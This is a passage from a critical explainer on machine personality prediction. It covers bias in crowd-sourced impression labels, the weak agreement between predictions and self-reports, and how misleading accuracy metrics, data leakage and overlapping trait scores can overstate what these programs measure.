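| Friendly | 55.3% | 61.6% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| Authentic | 49.7% | 48.4% | 52.4% | 56.6% |
| Organised | 52.1% | 54.5% | 53.2% | 56.6% |
| Comfortable | 51.4% | 52.7% | 52.2% | 55.5% |
| Imaginative | 53.6% | 59.6% | 53.6% | 59.1% |
| Invite to interview | 51.8% | 53.6% | 53.0% | 56.8% |

Women did better than men on everything except authenticity, where they were nearly level. Caucasian speakers did better than African-American speakers on every question, though this gap was mostly between women. Workers chose to interview the Caucasian speaker 54.4% of the time when both speakers were women and 51.2% of the time when both were men. They treated Asian and Caucasian speakers much more equally, choosing to interview the Asian speaker 50.9% of the time.

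The raw differences are small, and the number of pairs makes them look more precise than they are. Workers gave a definite answer to the interview question for 59,387 pairs of an African-American and a Caucasian speaker, but African-American speakers appear in only about 1,100 clips (11%), probably from fewer than 400 videos. The Asian speakers probably come from about a hundred videos, so a few unusually lively people could shift their results.

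Converting choices into scores enlarged nearly all the gaps. For friendliness, the difference between women and men grew from 10.6 percentage points to 24.9 (the remaining pairs had tied scores). Jacques Junior and colleagues conclude that the conversion may magnify bias, but some of this growth is built into the comparison. If every woman's score were exactly 0.2 points above every man's before rescaling, the formula implies that workers would choose the woman only 55% of the time, because a small lead often loses. Yet her score would be higher in every pair. The scores would not exaggerate the workers' slight preference, but anyone who ranked speakers by score, such as a recruiter, would always place the woman above the man.

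The researchers used programs to estimate speakers' attractiveness and age from their faces. They compared only Caucasian speakers of the same gender, so that ethnicity and gender would not affect the result. Workers tended to choose the speaker the program rated as more attractive, and did so more often as the difference in attractiveness grew. The effect was stronger when both speakers were women. Workers tended to favour older men over younger ones, except on friendliness and imagination, but younger women over older ones on nearly every question. These estimates are rough. The age program was wrong by about seven years on average in tests, and the attractiveness program was trained on the opinions of 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27.

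None of these figures proves prejudice by itself. The women in these videos may have smiled more than the men, and workers may have called them friendlier for that reason. To separate the effects of behaviour and stereotypes, researchers would need actors of different ages and ethnicities to deliver the same lines in the same way. Still, a person's good looks seem unlikely to indicate how organised they are. Whatever the cause of the differences, a program trained on these labels is likely to learn them.

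Programs can even predict these labels better by learning the workers' biases. In *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis*, Pérez Principi, Palmero and colleagues (2019) gave a program estimates of the speaker's age, attractiveness, gender, ethnicity and facial expression, as well as the video and sound. They wanted to improve its predictions by exploiting how these attributes influenced the workers. The best version combined pictures and sound with age, expression and attractiveness. This is a real improvement if the goal is to predict impressions, but a buyer who takes the output for a person's actual traits would be relying on a program that has become better at judging people by their looks.

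### Why programs match impressions better than self-reports

A program has the same evidence as the worker who judged the clip, while people who rate themselves also draw on years of experience that the clip doesn't show. To test how much this difference matters, researchers need both a stranger's rating and a self-rating for each person.

Segalin, Perina and colleagues, in *The Pictures we Like are our Image*, used such a dataset, PsychoFlickr, which holds 200 favourite pictures from each of 300 users of the photo-sharing site Flickr. The users completed the ten-item BFI-10 about themselves, and 12 strangers who looked at the pictures answered the same items about each user. The program's best correlation was 0.68 with the strangers' ratings and 0.26 with the self-reports. An earlier study of the same users reached 0.62 and 0.22 with different methods.

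Random error in the questionnaire explains little of this gap. If two strangers' ratings correlate at 0.30, as two observers' ratings of one person typically do, the average of 12 strangers' ratings has a reliability of 0.84. The BFI-10's average retest reliability is 0.75. Correcting each correlation for random error in its label gives 0.74 for the impressions (0.68 ÷ √0.84) and 0.30 for the self-reports (0.26 ÷ √0.75).

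Missing evidence may not explain all of it either. Segalin and colleagues report agreement of 0.32 to 0.55 between the strangers' ratings and the self-reports, depending on the trait. If these figures are correlations, as they appear to be, the strangers' ratings matched the self-reports more closely than the program's predictions did, using the same pictures. The program learned from only 300 people, and a weak relationship takes more examples to learn than a strong one.

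The contrast looks even starker with video. Liao, Song and Gunes (2022) tested 15 kinds of model under the same conditions in *An Open-source Benchmark of Deep Learning Models*, using First Impressions and UDIVA, a dataset with self-reports. UDIVA has 90.5 hours of recordings of 147 people talking, building Lego and playing games in pairs. First Impressions contests score programs by one minus their average error, but Liao and colleagues also used the concordance correlation coefficient, which resembles an ordinary correlation but also falls when the predictions have the wrong average or spread.

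On First Impressions, the best model averaged 0.63 across the five traits, but it scored about zero on the self-reports. The best score on the self-reports was 0.18, from a model that reached 0.61 on First Impressions. Most models that used only sound could barely predict the self-reports. Liao and colleagues suggest that a program can readily judge people as an outside observer would, but that self-reported personality is internal and harder to infer from behaviour.

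This comparison is weaker evidence than PsychoFlickr because the two datasets contain different people in different situations. UDIVA also has far fewer people to learn from, and Liao and colleagues found that their results on First Impressions kept improving as they added training clips. Parents answered the questionnaires for the youngest children in UDIVA, so not all of its labels are self-reports. The kind of label probably explains much of the gap, but the benchmark cannot show how much.

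The benchmark results hint at what the models use, because models that judged single frames predicted impressions better on average than models designed to follow movement. Jacques Junior and colleagues' 2018 survey describes a similar finding, that one frame held enough information to predict the workers' judgements. A single frame can show a face, an expression, clothes and perhaps a bedroom wall, but not whether someone interrupts people or finishes what they start.

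A program that judges people from the same clips as the workers can also make the same mistakes. Suppose a man with a heavy cold records a clip in a flat, hoarse voice. The workers rate him as unfriendly, and so does a program that has learned to associate flat voices with unfriendliness. The match raises the program's score, although both ratings are wrong for the same reason.

### When an impression is the right target

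Ponce-López and colleagues acknowledge that predicting impressions differs from evaluating real traits, but call it "equally useful" in settings such as job interviews and dating. This defence is partly convincing, because impressions have consequences whether or not they are accurate. Segalin and colleagues argue that the traits people attribute to someone influence how they treat that person, especially early in an acquaintance. The 2018 survey cites an experiment in which people judged the competence of US Senate candidates from their faces alone. The candidate they rated more competent won in 72.4% of races.

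Some users want to know how they appear to strangers, which is what these labels record. A candidate practising for an interview may want to know that she seems uneasy on camera, even if she is calm, and a personality questionnaire would not measure that. Escalante and colleagues propose that programs trained on these labels could help expose bias in human assessors by showing what in a candidate's appearance led an assessor to reject the candidate. This only works if the program reproduces the assessor's bias.

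Even then, the raters should resemble the people whose impressions matter. The First Impressions workers were pretending to recruit, saw each speaker for 15 seconds and mostly watched video bloggers. The dataset doesn't include the workers' age, gender or culture. The 2018 survey describes a study in which Western participants were more reliable than Asian participants at recognising faces designed to look extraverted or trustworthy. A coach in Seoul who wants to tell clients how they come across to local interviewers would need ratings from people like those interviewers.

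The defence fails once someone uses the score as evidence of what a person is like. A high score for "organised" means that workers tended to choose this clip over others, and nobody checked whether the speaker is organised. Strangers' impressions contain some information about traits, most of all about extraversion, but they correlate only weakly with self-reports. Appearance can also distract people from better evidence. The 2018 survey reports research by Christopher Olivola and Alexander Todorov in which people judged others' characteristics less accurately than they would have if they had ignored appearance.

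An accurate forecast of an interviewer's impression does not justify acting on it. If interviewers prefer attractive candidates, a program can predict this correctly, and an employer who follows its scores will apply the same preference to every applicant. Two researchers who had helped create the dataset also co-wrote the 2020 reanalysis, which warns that these technologies are not ready for job interviews or any other decision that determines people's opportunities.

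## What a reported accuracy figure means

A vendor could truthfully advertise any of three figures for the program that won the 2016 First Impressions contest. Its final score, which is one minus the average error, was 0.913 according to ChaLearn's announcement of the results. Ponce-López and colleagues also evaluated its predictions in two other ways. They reported an R² of 0.45, which is the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for. They also divided the clips into a high and a low group and calculated an AUC of 0.82, which is the chance that the program gives a higher score to a random clip from the high group than to a random clip from the low one.

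Researchers use many such measures. Of the 218 studies in Novikov and colleagues' review that built a program, 96 reported accuracy (40 of them reported only that), 63 reported F1 and 32 reported a correlation. Reviewers often list these figures together. *Using transformers and Bi-LSTM with sentence embeddings*, a study of openness, cites an accuracy of 60% to 75% from one project and an F1 of 83% from another, but readers can't tell from these figures which program was better.

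Correlation is the most convenient scale for comparing accuracy figures, because it does not depend on the questionnaire's units or on where developers draw the line between high and low scores. R² is the easiest figure to convert, because it is the square of the correlation when the predictions have the right average and spread. An R² of 0.45 then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67.

### From accuracy to correlation

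Accuracy in the ordinary sense is the share of people a program puts in the right class. Suppose developers split the labels at the median, so that half the people count as high and half as low, and split the program's scores in the same way. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and are related in a straight line, then:

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

Here arcsin(r) is the angle whose sine is r, in radians. The formula comes from plotting each person as a point, with the label on one axis and the program's score on the other. When r is 0, the cloud of points is round, and each quarter of the plot holds 25% of the people. The program is right in two of the quarters (high label with high score, low with low), so its accuracy is 50%. When r is above 0, the cloud is an ellipse. Stretching the plot until the cloud is round again turns the quarters into wedges of unequal size, and each of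 the two "right" wedges has an angle of 90° plus arcsin(r). If r is 0.5, arcsin(r) is 30°, so the two wedges cover 240° of 360°, and the accuracy is 67%.

By the same formula, an r of 0.3 gives an accuracy of 60% and an r of 0.4 gives 63%. An accuracy of 90% would require an r of 0.95, but with most questionnaires, random error in the labels limits even a perfect program to an r of 0.82 to 0.92, or an accuracy of 81% to 87%.

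A similar formula gives the AUC when the classes are equal in size: ½ + 2 × arcsin(r ÷ √2) ÷ π. An r of 0.67 gives 0.82, which matches the contest winner's result. An r of 0.4 gives 0.68, which looks better than an accuracy of 63% but describes the same program.

These formulas work only when the classes are the same size, which they were not in the MBTI datasets. Even a split at the median rarely produces exact halves, because questionnaire scores are whole numbers and many people share the median score.

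Small samples also make accuracy figures imprecise. *The Use of Eye Gaze Data and Personality Traits*, a review of eye-tracking research, describes work by Berkovsky and colleagues that determined the personality traits of 21 participants with an accuracy of about 90%. If the program was right about 19 of them, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 70% to 99%, which corresponds to an r between 0.59 and almost 1.

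### Leaving out the people in the middle

Some developers remove people with average scores before testing a program, leaving only those who score clearly high or low. Novikov and colleagues found several studies that did this. The remaining people are easier to classify, so accuracy rises even though the program hasn't changed. The table shows the effect on programs of different quality, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

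| Correlation among everyone | Accuracy, everyone | Accuracy, highest and lowest quarters | Accuracy, highest and lowest tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 65% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 71% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 76% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 87% | 95% |

A program with an r of 0.3 that is tested only on the highest and lowest tenths of scorers appears more accurate than one with an r of 0.5 that is tested on everybody. Reporting a correlation instead does not solve the problem, because leaving out people with middling scores raises the correlation too. If r is 0.4 among everyone, it is about 0.51 among the highest and lowest quarters.

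Researchers can have good reasons to study extreme groups. For example, they need fewer participants to find out whether anxious people write differently if they compare only the most and least anxious. But a recruiter cannot leave out average candidates, because identifying them would require the labels the program is meant to predict. A buyer should therefore ask whether the developers tested the program on everyone they had labels for.

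### Recall, F1 and kappa

Accuracy can look good when one class is much larger than the other, so researchers often report other measures alongside it or instead of it. An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose 80 of 100 people have the label "organised" and 20 have the label "careless", and a program classifies them like this:

| Label | Program's answer: organised | Program's answer: careless |
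|---|---|---|
| Organised | 72 | 8 |
| Careless | 14 | 6 |

The program is right about 78 people. Always answering "organised" would be right about 80.

*Recall* is the share of a class that the program finds. Here it is 90% for organised people (72 of 80) and 30% for careless people (6 of 20). Recall is informative only when the developer reports it for every class. A developer who reports only the first figure makes the program look good, and could raise that figure to 100% by having the program call everyone organised.

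*F1* combines recall with precision, which is the share of the program's answers for a class that are right. For "organised", precision is 72 out of 86, or 84%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower figure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This gives 87% for "organised" and 35% for "careless". The score for the larger class again makes the program look better than it is, since always answering "organised" would score 89%. The equally weighted average of the two classes, called macro F1, is 61%, compared with 44% for always answering "organised", so by this measure the program has learned something. Novikov and colleagues found that papers often do not specify which class or which kind of average their F1 refers to, so in this example a reader would not know whether the F1 was 35%, 61% or 87%.

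*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance agreement much as Fleiss' kappa does, which Li and colleagues used for their annotators, but it compares only two sets of answers. The program answers "organised" for 86% of people, and 80% have that label, so the two would match by chance for 0.86 × 0.80, or 69%, of people. For "careless", the figure is 0.14 × 0.20, or 3%. Chance agreement is therefore about 72%, and kappa is (0.78 − 0.716) ÷ (1 − 0.716), or 0.23.

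Kappa is harder to inflate than the other measures, but developers can still choose a favourable version. When there are three or more ordered classes, such as low, medium and high, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. For example, if a program has an r of 0.5 and both labels and scores are divided into equal thirds, it puts 49% of people in the right third. Its ordinary kappa is 0.24, but the common version that weights errors by the square of their distance gives 0.41. Partial credit is reasonable when confusing low with medium matters less than confusing low with high, but a weighted kappa from one study should not be compared with an ordinary kappa from another.

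### One minus the average error

The First Impressions score is the easiest to misread. It is based on the mean absolute error, which ignores whether a prediction was too high or too low, and the organisers called the score "mean accuracy". Novikov and colleagues note that some reviewers have mistaken it for the share of correct answers. Researchers still use the score, for example in *Multi-modal expressive personality recognition in data non-ideal audiovisual* (2025).

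The labels run from 0 to 1, but most lie near the middle, so a guess near the middle is usually close. If the labels follow a bell curve, a program that predicts the average for everyone has a mean absolute error of about 0.80 times their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If the standard deviation is 0.15, the error is 0.12 and the program scores 0.88 without analyzing any videos.

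If the predictions correlate with the labels at r and are on the right scale, the error is multiplied by √(1 − r²). When r is 0.7, this factor is 0.71, so the error falls from 0.12 to about 0.085 and the score rises to 0.91. The scores of a useless program and a fairly good one therefore differ by only about 0.03. Programs with an r of 0.3 to 0.5 score between 0.886 and 0.896.

The assumed standard deviation of 0.15 is close to the real value. Escalante and colleagues calculated how accurate it would have been to guess the average every time in the 2017 contest. The accuracy ranged from 0.875 for conscientiousness to 0.894 for agreeableness, with a mean of 0.881 across the five traits. If the labels are bell-shaped, that mean implies an average standard deviation of 0.149. One of the four ranked teams did worse than guessing the average, with a mean accuracy of 0.875.

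The winning team's mean was 0.917, which implies an r of about 0.72 by the formula above. Escalante and colleagues also used the winning system to sort clips into above and below average. It sorted 75.6% correctly, averaged over the traits, and the arcsine formula predicts 75% for an r of 0.72. The system can therefore be called 92% or 76% accurate, and a buyer would probably take either figure to mean the share of people it got right.

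Liao and colleagues' benchmark shows that the score reveals little about weak programs. One model that used only video scored 0.881, but its predictions had a concordance of 0.000 with the labels, apparently because it had learned to give every clip roughly the same answer. The highest plausible score was 0.913, from a model with a concordance of 0.57. The table also lists a score of 0.990, but that model's concordance was only 0.60, so the figure is almost certainly a misprint. Researchers have also found low errors alongside near-zero correlations in language models.

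A real loss of quality can also look trivial on this scale. Ghassemi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unsupervised Multimodal Learning for Dependency-Free Personality Recognition* that 84% of the official test clips in First Impressions came from a YouTube channel that also supplied training clips. A program could do well on those clips by recognising a person it had already seen. When the researchers divided the clips so that no channel appeared in more than one set, their program's score fell only from 0.919 to 0.908, but its R² fell from 0.51 to 0.37, which corresponds to a drop in r from about 0.72 to 0.61.

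Ghassemi and colleagues took the similar scores as a sign that their method did not overfit to one division of the data, and attributed the fall in R² to the shared speakers. The R² is the better guide. Some of the fall may have another cause. Liao and colleagues also got worse results when they stopped using the official division, and they suspect that its test clips happen to be easy. Either way, a buyer whose applicants are all new to the program should expect a result closer to the lower figure.

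Pérez Principi and colleagues defend the contest score by pointing out that a small gain represents a large improvement, because the average guess already reaches about 88%. They are right, since moving from 0.881 to 0.917 removes about 30% of the error. The simplest way to show this is to divide a program's error by the error of the average guess and subtract the result from 1, so that the guess scores 0 and perfect predictions score 1. The 2016 organisers proposed this version, but the values they published look too high. One team received 0.19 even though its predictions explained only 0.4% of the variation. The R² values in the same paper are easier to trust.

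Measuring accuracy by average error also favors cautious predictions, because predicting a score close to the average reduces the expected error when someone is hard to assess. As a result, the program's scores bunch around the average. Ponce-López and colleagues saw this in the contest entries, and *Enhancing Apparent Personality Trait Analysis with Cross-Modal Embeddings* (2024) attributes it to the labels' bell-shaped distribution. For someone with an unusual label, the prediction will usually be too moderate.

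This also applies to text analysis. *A large-scale, in-depth analysis of developers' personalities in the Apache ecosystem* (2019) cites results for IBM's text-analysis product Personality Insights, which had a mean absolute error of about 0.12 and a correlation of about 0.33. If the labels are bell-shaped and the predictions well scaled, a correlation of 0.33 means the error is only about 6% lower than a constant guess would give, even though 0.12 sounds small. Developers of these tools who report an error should also report the error of a constant guess for the same people. It is also good practice to report a correlation. *Using Personality Detection Tools for Software Engineering Research* (2021) reports two kinds of correlation and two kinds of error for each program.

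### The 2021 review and the averages around it

Novikov and colleagues attempted the largest conversion of this kind. They wanted to find out how closely programs agreed with people's self-reports. Of their 220 papers, all published from 2017 onwards, they compared results only from the 44 that explicitly described separate training, validation (tuning) and test phases.

Sixteen of the 44 papers reported only error measures, which cannot be converted to a correlation unless the spread of the labels is known. Thirteen of those used the First Impressions dataset. The team dropped all sixteen, plus four others for reasons such as missing class sizes for MBTI types, which left 24.

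For these, they simulated the conversion instead of deriving a formula for each measure. For each correlation from -1 to 1, in steps of 0.01, they generated 10 million imaginary people whose labels and predictions each followed a bell curve and correlated at that value. They then calculated accuracy, F1 and other measures for each simulated group and put the results in a table. To convert a published accuracy, they found the nearest accuracy in the table and read off the correlation. The same method works for extreme groups and unequal classes, as long as a paper describes them.

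They concluded that the highest credible correlations with self-reports were between 0.42 and 0.48, depending on the trait. This corresponds to classifying 64% to 66% of people correctly as above or below the median. These figures come from the best results they considered believable, so a typical program did worse.

Novikov and colleagues had to judge which results were believable. They set aside a study of 282 Facebook users that reported results equivalent to correlations above 0.6 for all five traits, and a study of 58 people with body sensors that reached about 0.75 for neuroticism, because the researchers might have prepared the material using the whole dataset, including the people reserved for testing. Another study reported accuracies of 95% to 100%, but people's own results are less consistent than that when they take the same test twice. Some converted correlations were as low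 as -0.43, probably because the conversion assumed that each study had split people into equal halves, and those studies had not. The limits are therefore approximate, and they predate today's large language models.

Averages from other reviews are somewhat lower. According to *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, a 2018 meta-analysis of social media studies by Azucar and colleagues found average correlations of 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for openness, 0.35 for conscientiousness, 0.33 for neuroticism and 0.29 for agreeableness. A 2020 meta-analysis by Davide Marengo and Christian Montag found an overall average of about 0.3, in line with the average cited more recently in *Twenty Years of Personality Computing*.

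These averages may be too high. Novikov and colleagues report that six of the 23 studies in Marengo and Montag's analysis did not use separate test data. Marengo and Montag found no difference in results between studies that used separate test data and those that didn't, but with so few studies, this is weak evidence that omitting it is harmless.

Researchers have described correlations of this size very differently. *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints* (2022) quotes one meta-analysis's claim that digital traces predict psychological characteristics "with remarkable accuracy". It also quotes Azucar and colleagues, who wrote that the results matched the usual "correlational upper-limit" for predicting personality from behaviour. Like Mischel's personality coefficient, that limit describes what researchers have typically found rather than a mathematical maximum, and Park's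 Facebook models exceeded it.

There is no agreed minimum correlation for using one measure in place of another. Novikov and colleagues found only one study on the question, in which Kevin Carlson and Andrew Herdman (2012) advised against substitutes that correlate below 0.5 with the original. Even at 0.5, a questionnaire score could mathematically correlate at 0.5 with an outcome while the program's score correlates at -0.5 with it, but only if the program's errors were systematic and closely tied to the outcome. The difference is usually smaller in practice. When two measures correlated at only 0.3, their correlations with an outcome still differed by less than 0.1 in 45% of the cases Carlson and Herdman collected.

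### What the score means for one person

Suppose the correlation between a program's scores and scores on a conscientiousness questionnaire is 0.4, near the top of the credible range. The program scores a candidate, Maria, one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84% of people. Her questionnaire score is probably closer to average. The best estimate of it is the correlation times her program score, or 0.4 standard deviations above average.

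The uncertainty around this estimate is large. Among people with the same program score as Maria, the questionnaire scores have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.4²), or 0.92, compared with 1 in the whole population. About 95% of them fall within 1.96 times that distance of the estimate:

0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.92, or from about -1.4 to 2.2

So Maria's questionnaire score could fall anywhere from the bottom tenth to the top few per cent. Without the program, the 95% range would be -1.96 to 1.96, only about 9% wider. She has a 67% chance of scoring above the median on the questionnaire, compared with 50% for someone picked at random, and a 26% chance of scoring at least one standard deviation above average, as her program score suggests.

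A second questionnaire would be much more informative. Henry and colleagues found a typical retest reliability of 0.88 for the HEXACO-100. At that reliability, someone who scored one standard deviation above average the first time would be expected to score 0.88 standard deviations above average the second time, with a 95% range of about -0.05 to 1.8. They would have a 97% chance of scoring above the median.

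Comparing two people doesn't help much either. When r is 0.4, the arcsine formula also gives a 63% chance that a program ranks two randomly chosen people in the same order as the questionnaire. If one person scores a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, the chance rises to 73%.

All these figures concern Maria's questionnaire score. Inferring her actual conscientiousness or her performance at work adds further uncertainty. A product that returns a single number, or a paragraph beginning "You are highly organised", conceals a probable range that runs from quite careless to extremely organised and covers most of the population. Developers could print the range next to the score, but few clients would pay for such an imprecise result.

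### Uses that need only an average

A correlation of 0.4 can still be useful when nobody needs an accurate score for a particular person. Take 100 people who each score one standard deviation above average, as Maria did. If the program's errors are independent from one person to the next, they largely cancel out, and the group's average questionnaire score will probably be between 0.22 and 0.58 standard deviations above average. This estimate is ten times as precise as the estimate for Maria.

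Market researchers and social scientists often want this kind of answer. Novikov and colleagues describe one project that compared the predicted traits of two car brands' followers on social media, and another that compared occupations on Twitter. An advertiser who shows predicted extraverts a lively version of an advertisement loses little when the program misjudges one of them.

An employer who screens thousands of applicants can benefit from a program that misjudges many of them, but the applicants rejected in error are harmed. If the employer shortlists the 10% with the highest program scores, that group's questionnaire scores will average 0.70 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants. But about 23 in every 100 people on the shortlist will be below the median on the questionnaire, and many rejected applicants will be above it.

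Averaging over a large sample removes only errors that differ from person to person. If a program treats young people's slang as a sign of carelessness, as Gjurković warned, it will make the same mistake about most young people, and a sample of a million will not correct it. A comparison between age groups would then measure differences in how they write rather than differences in personality. Before relying on group averages, researchers should give a personality questionnaire to a sample from each group and check that the average gap between the program's scores and the questionnaire scores is about the same for every group.

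## Whether the machine's scores behave like a sound personality test

Two programs can agree equally well with a questionnaire and still differ in ways that matter to a buyer. One may give an applicant a similar score a month later, while the other gives a very different one. One may work on job interviews, while the other works only on the kind of Facebook posts its developers trained it on. Psychologists have checks that detect these differences, which can't be seen from the correlation with the questionnaire. Developers seldom run these checks, although most would need only a little extra data.

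### People who appear in both training and test data

If the same person appears in both the training and the test data, a program can score well by recognising a face, a bedroom wall or a favourite phrase and repeating the label that went with it. Novikov and colleagues report that more than 80% of the validation and test clips in First Impressions come from the same videos as clips in the training set. In several other video and speech collections, each clip is also a separate case, and some essay collections hold more than one text per student.

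Suppose that 80% of test clips have another clip from the same video in the training data, and that the labels of two clips from one video correlate at 0.7. A program that only recognises speakers and copies the other clip's label, guessing at random for the remaining 20%, will have a correlation with the labels of about 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. That would be a respectable result, even though the program cannot assess a stranger.

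To prevent a program from scoring better because it has already seen the same people, developers should split the data by person, so that everything one person wrote or recorded is in either the training data or the test data. If they also test the program with a split that allows people to appear in both, the difference between the results shows how much it gained from familiar people. Ghassemi and colleagues' R² for First Impressions fell when they kept each YouTube channel on one side of the split.

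Developers can also shuffle the labels, so that each person's material carries someone else's score, and repeat the whole procedure. No program should beat the baseline on shuffled labels. If one does, it is either recognising people or benefiting from some other leak. A common leak comes from choosing features on the whole dataset, as in Stachl and colleagues' smartphone example. Shuffling exposes this mistake only if the developers choose the features again in the same way, using the shuffled labels.

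### New material

A program that works on new people may still fail on a different kind of writing or recording. Developers can test this by applying the finished program, unchanged, to people from another source who already have personality scores.

In *Automatic Extraction of Personality from Text* (2019), Akrami, Fernquist and colleagues built their training data from online texts for which annotators had judged the writer's personality. The paper calls the annotators experts, while Novikov and colleagues describe them as psychology students who did not know the writers. According to Novikov and colleagues, a model trained on forum texts of this kind had an R² below zero for every prediction when Akrami's team tested it on two other text collections labelled with self-reports.

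An R² below zero means that the program did worse than guessing the average for everybody. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the program's total squared error to the total squared error of that guess. In the earlier example, five people had questionnaire scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and program scores of 40, 10, 20, 30 and 50. The program's squared errors add up to 1,200, while guessing 30 every time gives 1,000, so R² is 1 − 1.2, or −0.2, even though the correlation is 0.4. Adding 15 points to every program score would leave the correlation unchanged but lower R² to about −1.3.

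Akrami's model may therefore have kept some ability to rank people, even though its scores were useless as they stood. The test also changed both the kind of text and the kind of label, so we cannot tell which change caused the failure. A buyer who wants to use such a model on job applications faces both changes too.

An and Levitan (2018), whose study Novikov and colleagues summarise, trained models on either Facebook texts or transcribed speech and tested them on the other. Accuracy was lower than for the best models trained on the same kind of material they were tested on, falling from 0.67 to 0.60 in one case and from 0.61 to 0.53 in the other. If the classes were equal in size, the arcsine formula converts these into larger falls in correlation, from about 0.51 to 0.31 and from 0.34 to 0.09.

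Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. Novikov and colleagues describe a study of stress and empathy in which models trained on Twitter did better on Facebook than Facebook models did on Twitter. In another study, a model that combined languages beat single-language models on three of five traits, so training on data from other sources sometimes helps.

Newer tests have had mixed results. *Personality prediction from task-oriented and open-domain human–machine dialogues*, a 2024 study, found that models trained on open-ended chats with a computer could not predict personality from task-oriented conversations, and that the reverse also failed. Fan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *How well can an AI chatbot infer personality?*, had more success with new people. In an announcement carried by HRO Today (2023), Juji, the company behind the chatbot, says that 1,440 people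 took part and calls the study "the most comprehensive validation of AI-inferred personality scores to date". Each participant talked with the chatbot for 20 to 30 minutes and completed a Big Five questionnaire.

Master HR, which sells conventional tests, is more critical of Fan's results in *Beyond personality tests* but agrees there was strong evidence that they carried over from one sample to another. However, the people in those samples had the same kind of conversation with the same kind of chatbot. Master HR notes little evidence that a person would get the same scores after answering a different set of questions. An employer who writes new questions for each job would need to test that.

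### Stability over time

Developers can test the stability of scores without labels by scoring the same people twice, using material from different occasions, and correlating the two sets of scores. Novikov and colleagues were surprised by how rarely researchers had done this.

The fullest evidence comes from a Facebook study by Park, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*. The researchers took 4,824 users whose data had not been used in training and divided their posts into four six-month periods. For each pair of periods they compared, they scored everyone who had written at least 1,000 words in both. Between one period and the next, the scores' average correlation across the five traits was 0.70, ranging from 0.62 for neuroticism to 0.76 for conscientiousness. Between the first and last periods, which were a year apart, the average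 fell to 0.61.

Park and colleagues compare these figures with a range of 0.65 to 0.85 for questionnaires, usually over shorter intervals. This is a good result for a program that reads whatever people happen to post, but it still leaves a lot of uncertainty about individuals. With a correlation of 0.70, someone who scores one standard deviation above average in one period will probably score between 0.7 standard deviations below average and 2.1 above it in the next.

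Stable scores are necessary for measuring a trait, but they do not show that the program is measuring one. A nurse who posts about night shifts all year may get the same score each time because of her job. Age, dialect and hobbies may also keep scores stable.

Stable scores also require enough material. Developers can check this by scoring two halves of one person's text separately and measuring how well the scores agree, which psychologists call split-half reliability. Master HR reports that the chatbot scores in Fan's study had acceptable split-half reliability, though lower than the questionnaire's, and that scores from separate occasions agreed about as well as scores from the two halves.

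In Novikov and colleagues' sample, only one study tested reliability in the conventional way. Its researchers predicted personality from recordings of brain activity and recorded some participants again 19 to 78 days later. The predicted traits were less stable than the self-reports. Novikov and colleagues excluded this study from their accuracy comparison because its researchers had used the whole dataset to prepare the data.

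### Whether five scores measure five traits

A personality profile with five scores should contain five pieces of information. Developers can check this by correlating the program's scores for different traits and comparing those correlations with the questionnaire's. This table gives the figures from Park's study.

| Pair of traits | Questionnaire | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness and agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.44 |
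| Extraversion and neuroticism | -0.34 | -0.43 |
| Conscientiousness and neuroticism | -0.31 | -0.41 |
| Agreeableness and neuroticism | -0.36 | -0.34 |
| Conscientiousness and extraversion | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion and agreeableness | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Openness and conscientiousness | 0.00 | -0.25 |
| Openness and extraversion | 0.13 | -0.17 |
| Openness and agreeableness | 0.07 | -0.12 |
| Openness and neuroticism | -0.08 | 0.06 |

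The program's scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness are far more closely linked than the questionnaire's. The program also rates open people as somewhat careless, although the questionnaire scores show no such connection.

Bleidorn and Hopwood recommend putting all these correlations in one grid, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, together with the correlations between the program and the questionnaire. Two measures of the same trait should agree more closely than measures of different traits. In Park's study, only openness met this strict standard. For each of the other four traits, the program's score correlated more strongly with one of its own scores for another trait than with the questionnaire score for the same trait. Its conscientiousness score, for example, correlated at 0.37 with self-reported conscientiousness but at 0.44 with its own agreeableness score. Park and colleagues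 nonetheless considered the traits adequately separated because, on average, the program's scores agreed more closely with self-reports of the same trait (0.38) than with one another.

The trait scores overlap partly because the same evidence affects more than one of them. Words such as "great" and "wonderful" raised the scores for both conscientiousness and agreeableness, and swearing lowered both. Bleidorn and Hopwood give a similar example from a study of Facebook "likes", where liking Hello Kitty predicted high openness and low conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. Developers could remove features that affect several traits, but Park and colleagues expect that this would reduce agreement with the questionnaire.

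This conflict arises even when a program makes the best use of its evidence. If posts reveal only how cheerful someone is, and cheerful people tend to be somewhat more agreeable and conscientious, the best estimate of each trait depends only on cheerfulness. The two estimates will then correlate modestly with their labels and perfectly with each other.

In results from Liu and colleagues (2016) and Kachur and colleagues (2020), Novikov and colleagues also found that predicted traits correlated with one another more strongly than self-reported traits did. A predicted trait was often more closely related to other traits than to the self-reported score for the same trait. The five scores from an existing text-analysis program also overlapped in the 2019 study of Apache software developers, where two underlying dimensions accounted for 72% of their variation.

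Kachur's team trained their program on face photographs labelled with self-reports. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, a critique of such research, objects that the team treated the program's accuracy as evidence that facial structure contains information about personality. A program could do better than chance by using other cues, such as grooming or expression. The overlap between the program's scores is another reason for doubt, because it suggests that the program was not detecting five separate traits.

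The chatbot in Fan's study separated traits better than earlier systems, but still imperfectly. Its scores correlated at 0.48 on average with self-reports of the same trait, and its scores for different traits correlated with each other at 0.35. Master HR lists this weak separation among the study's main problems.

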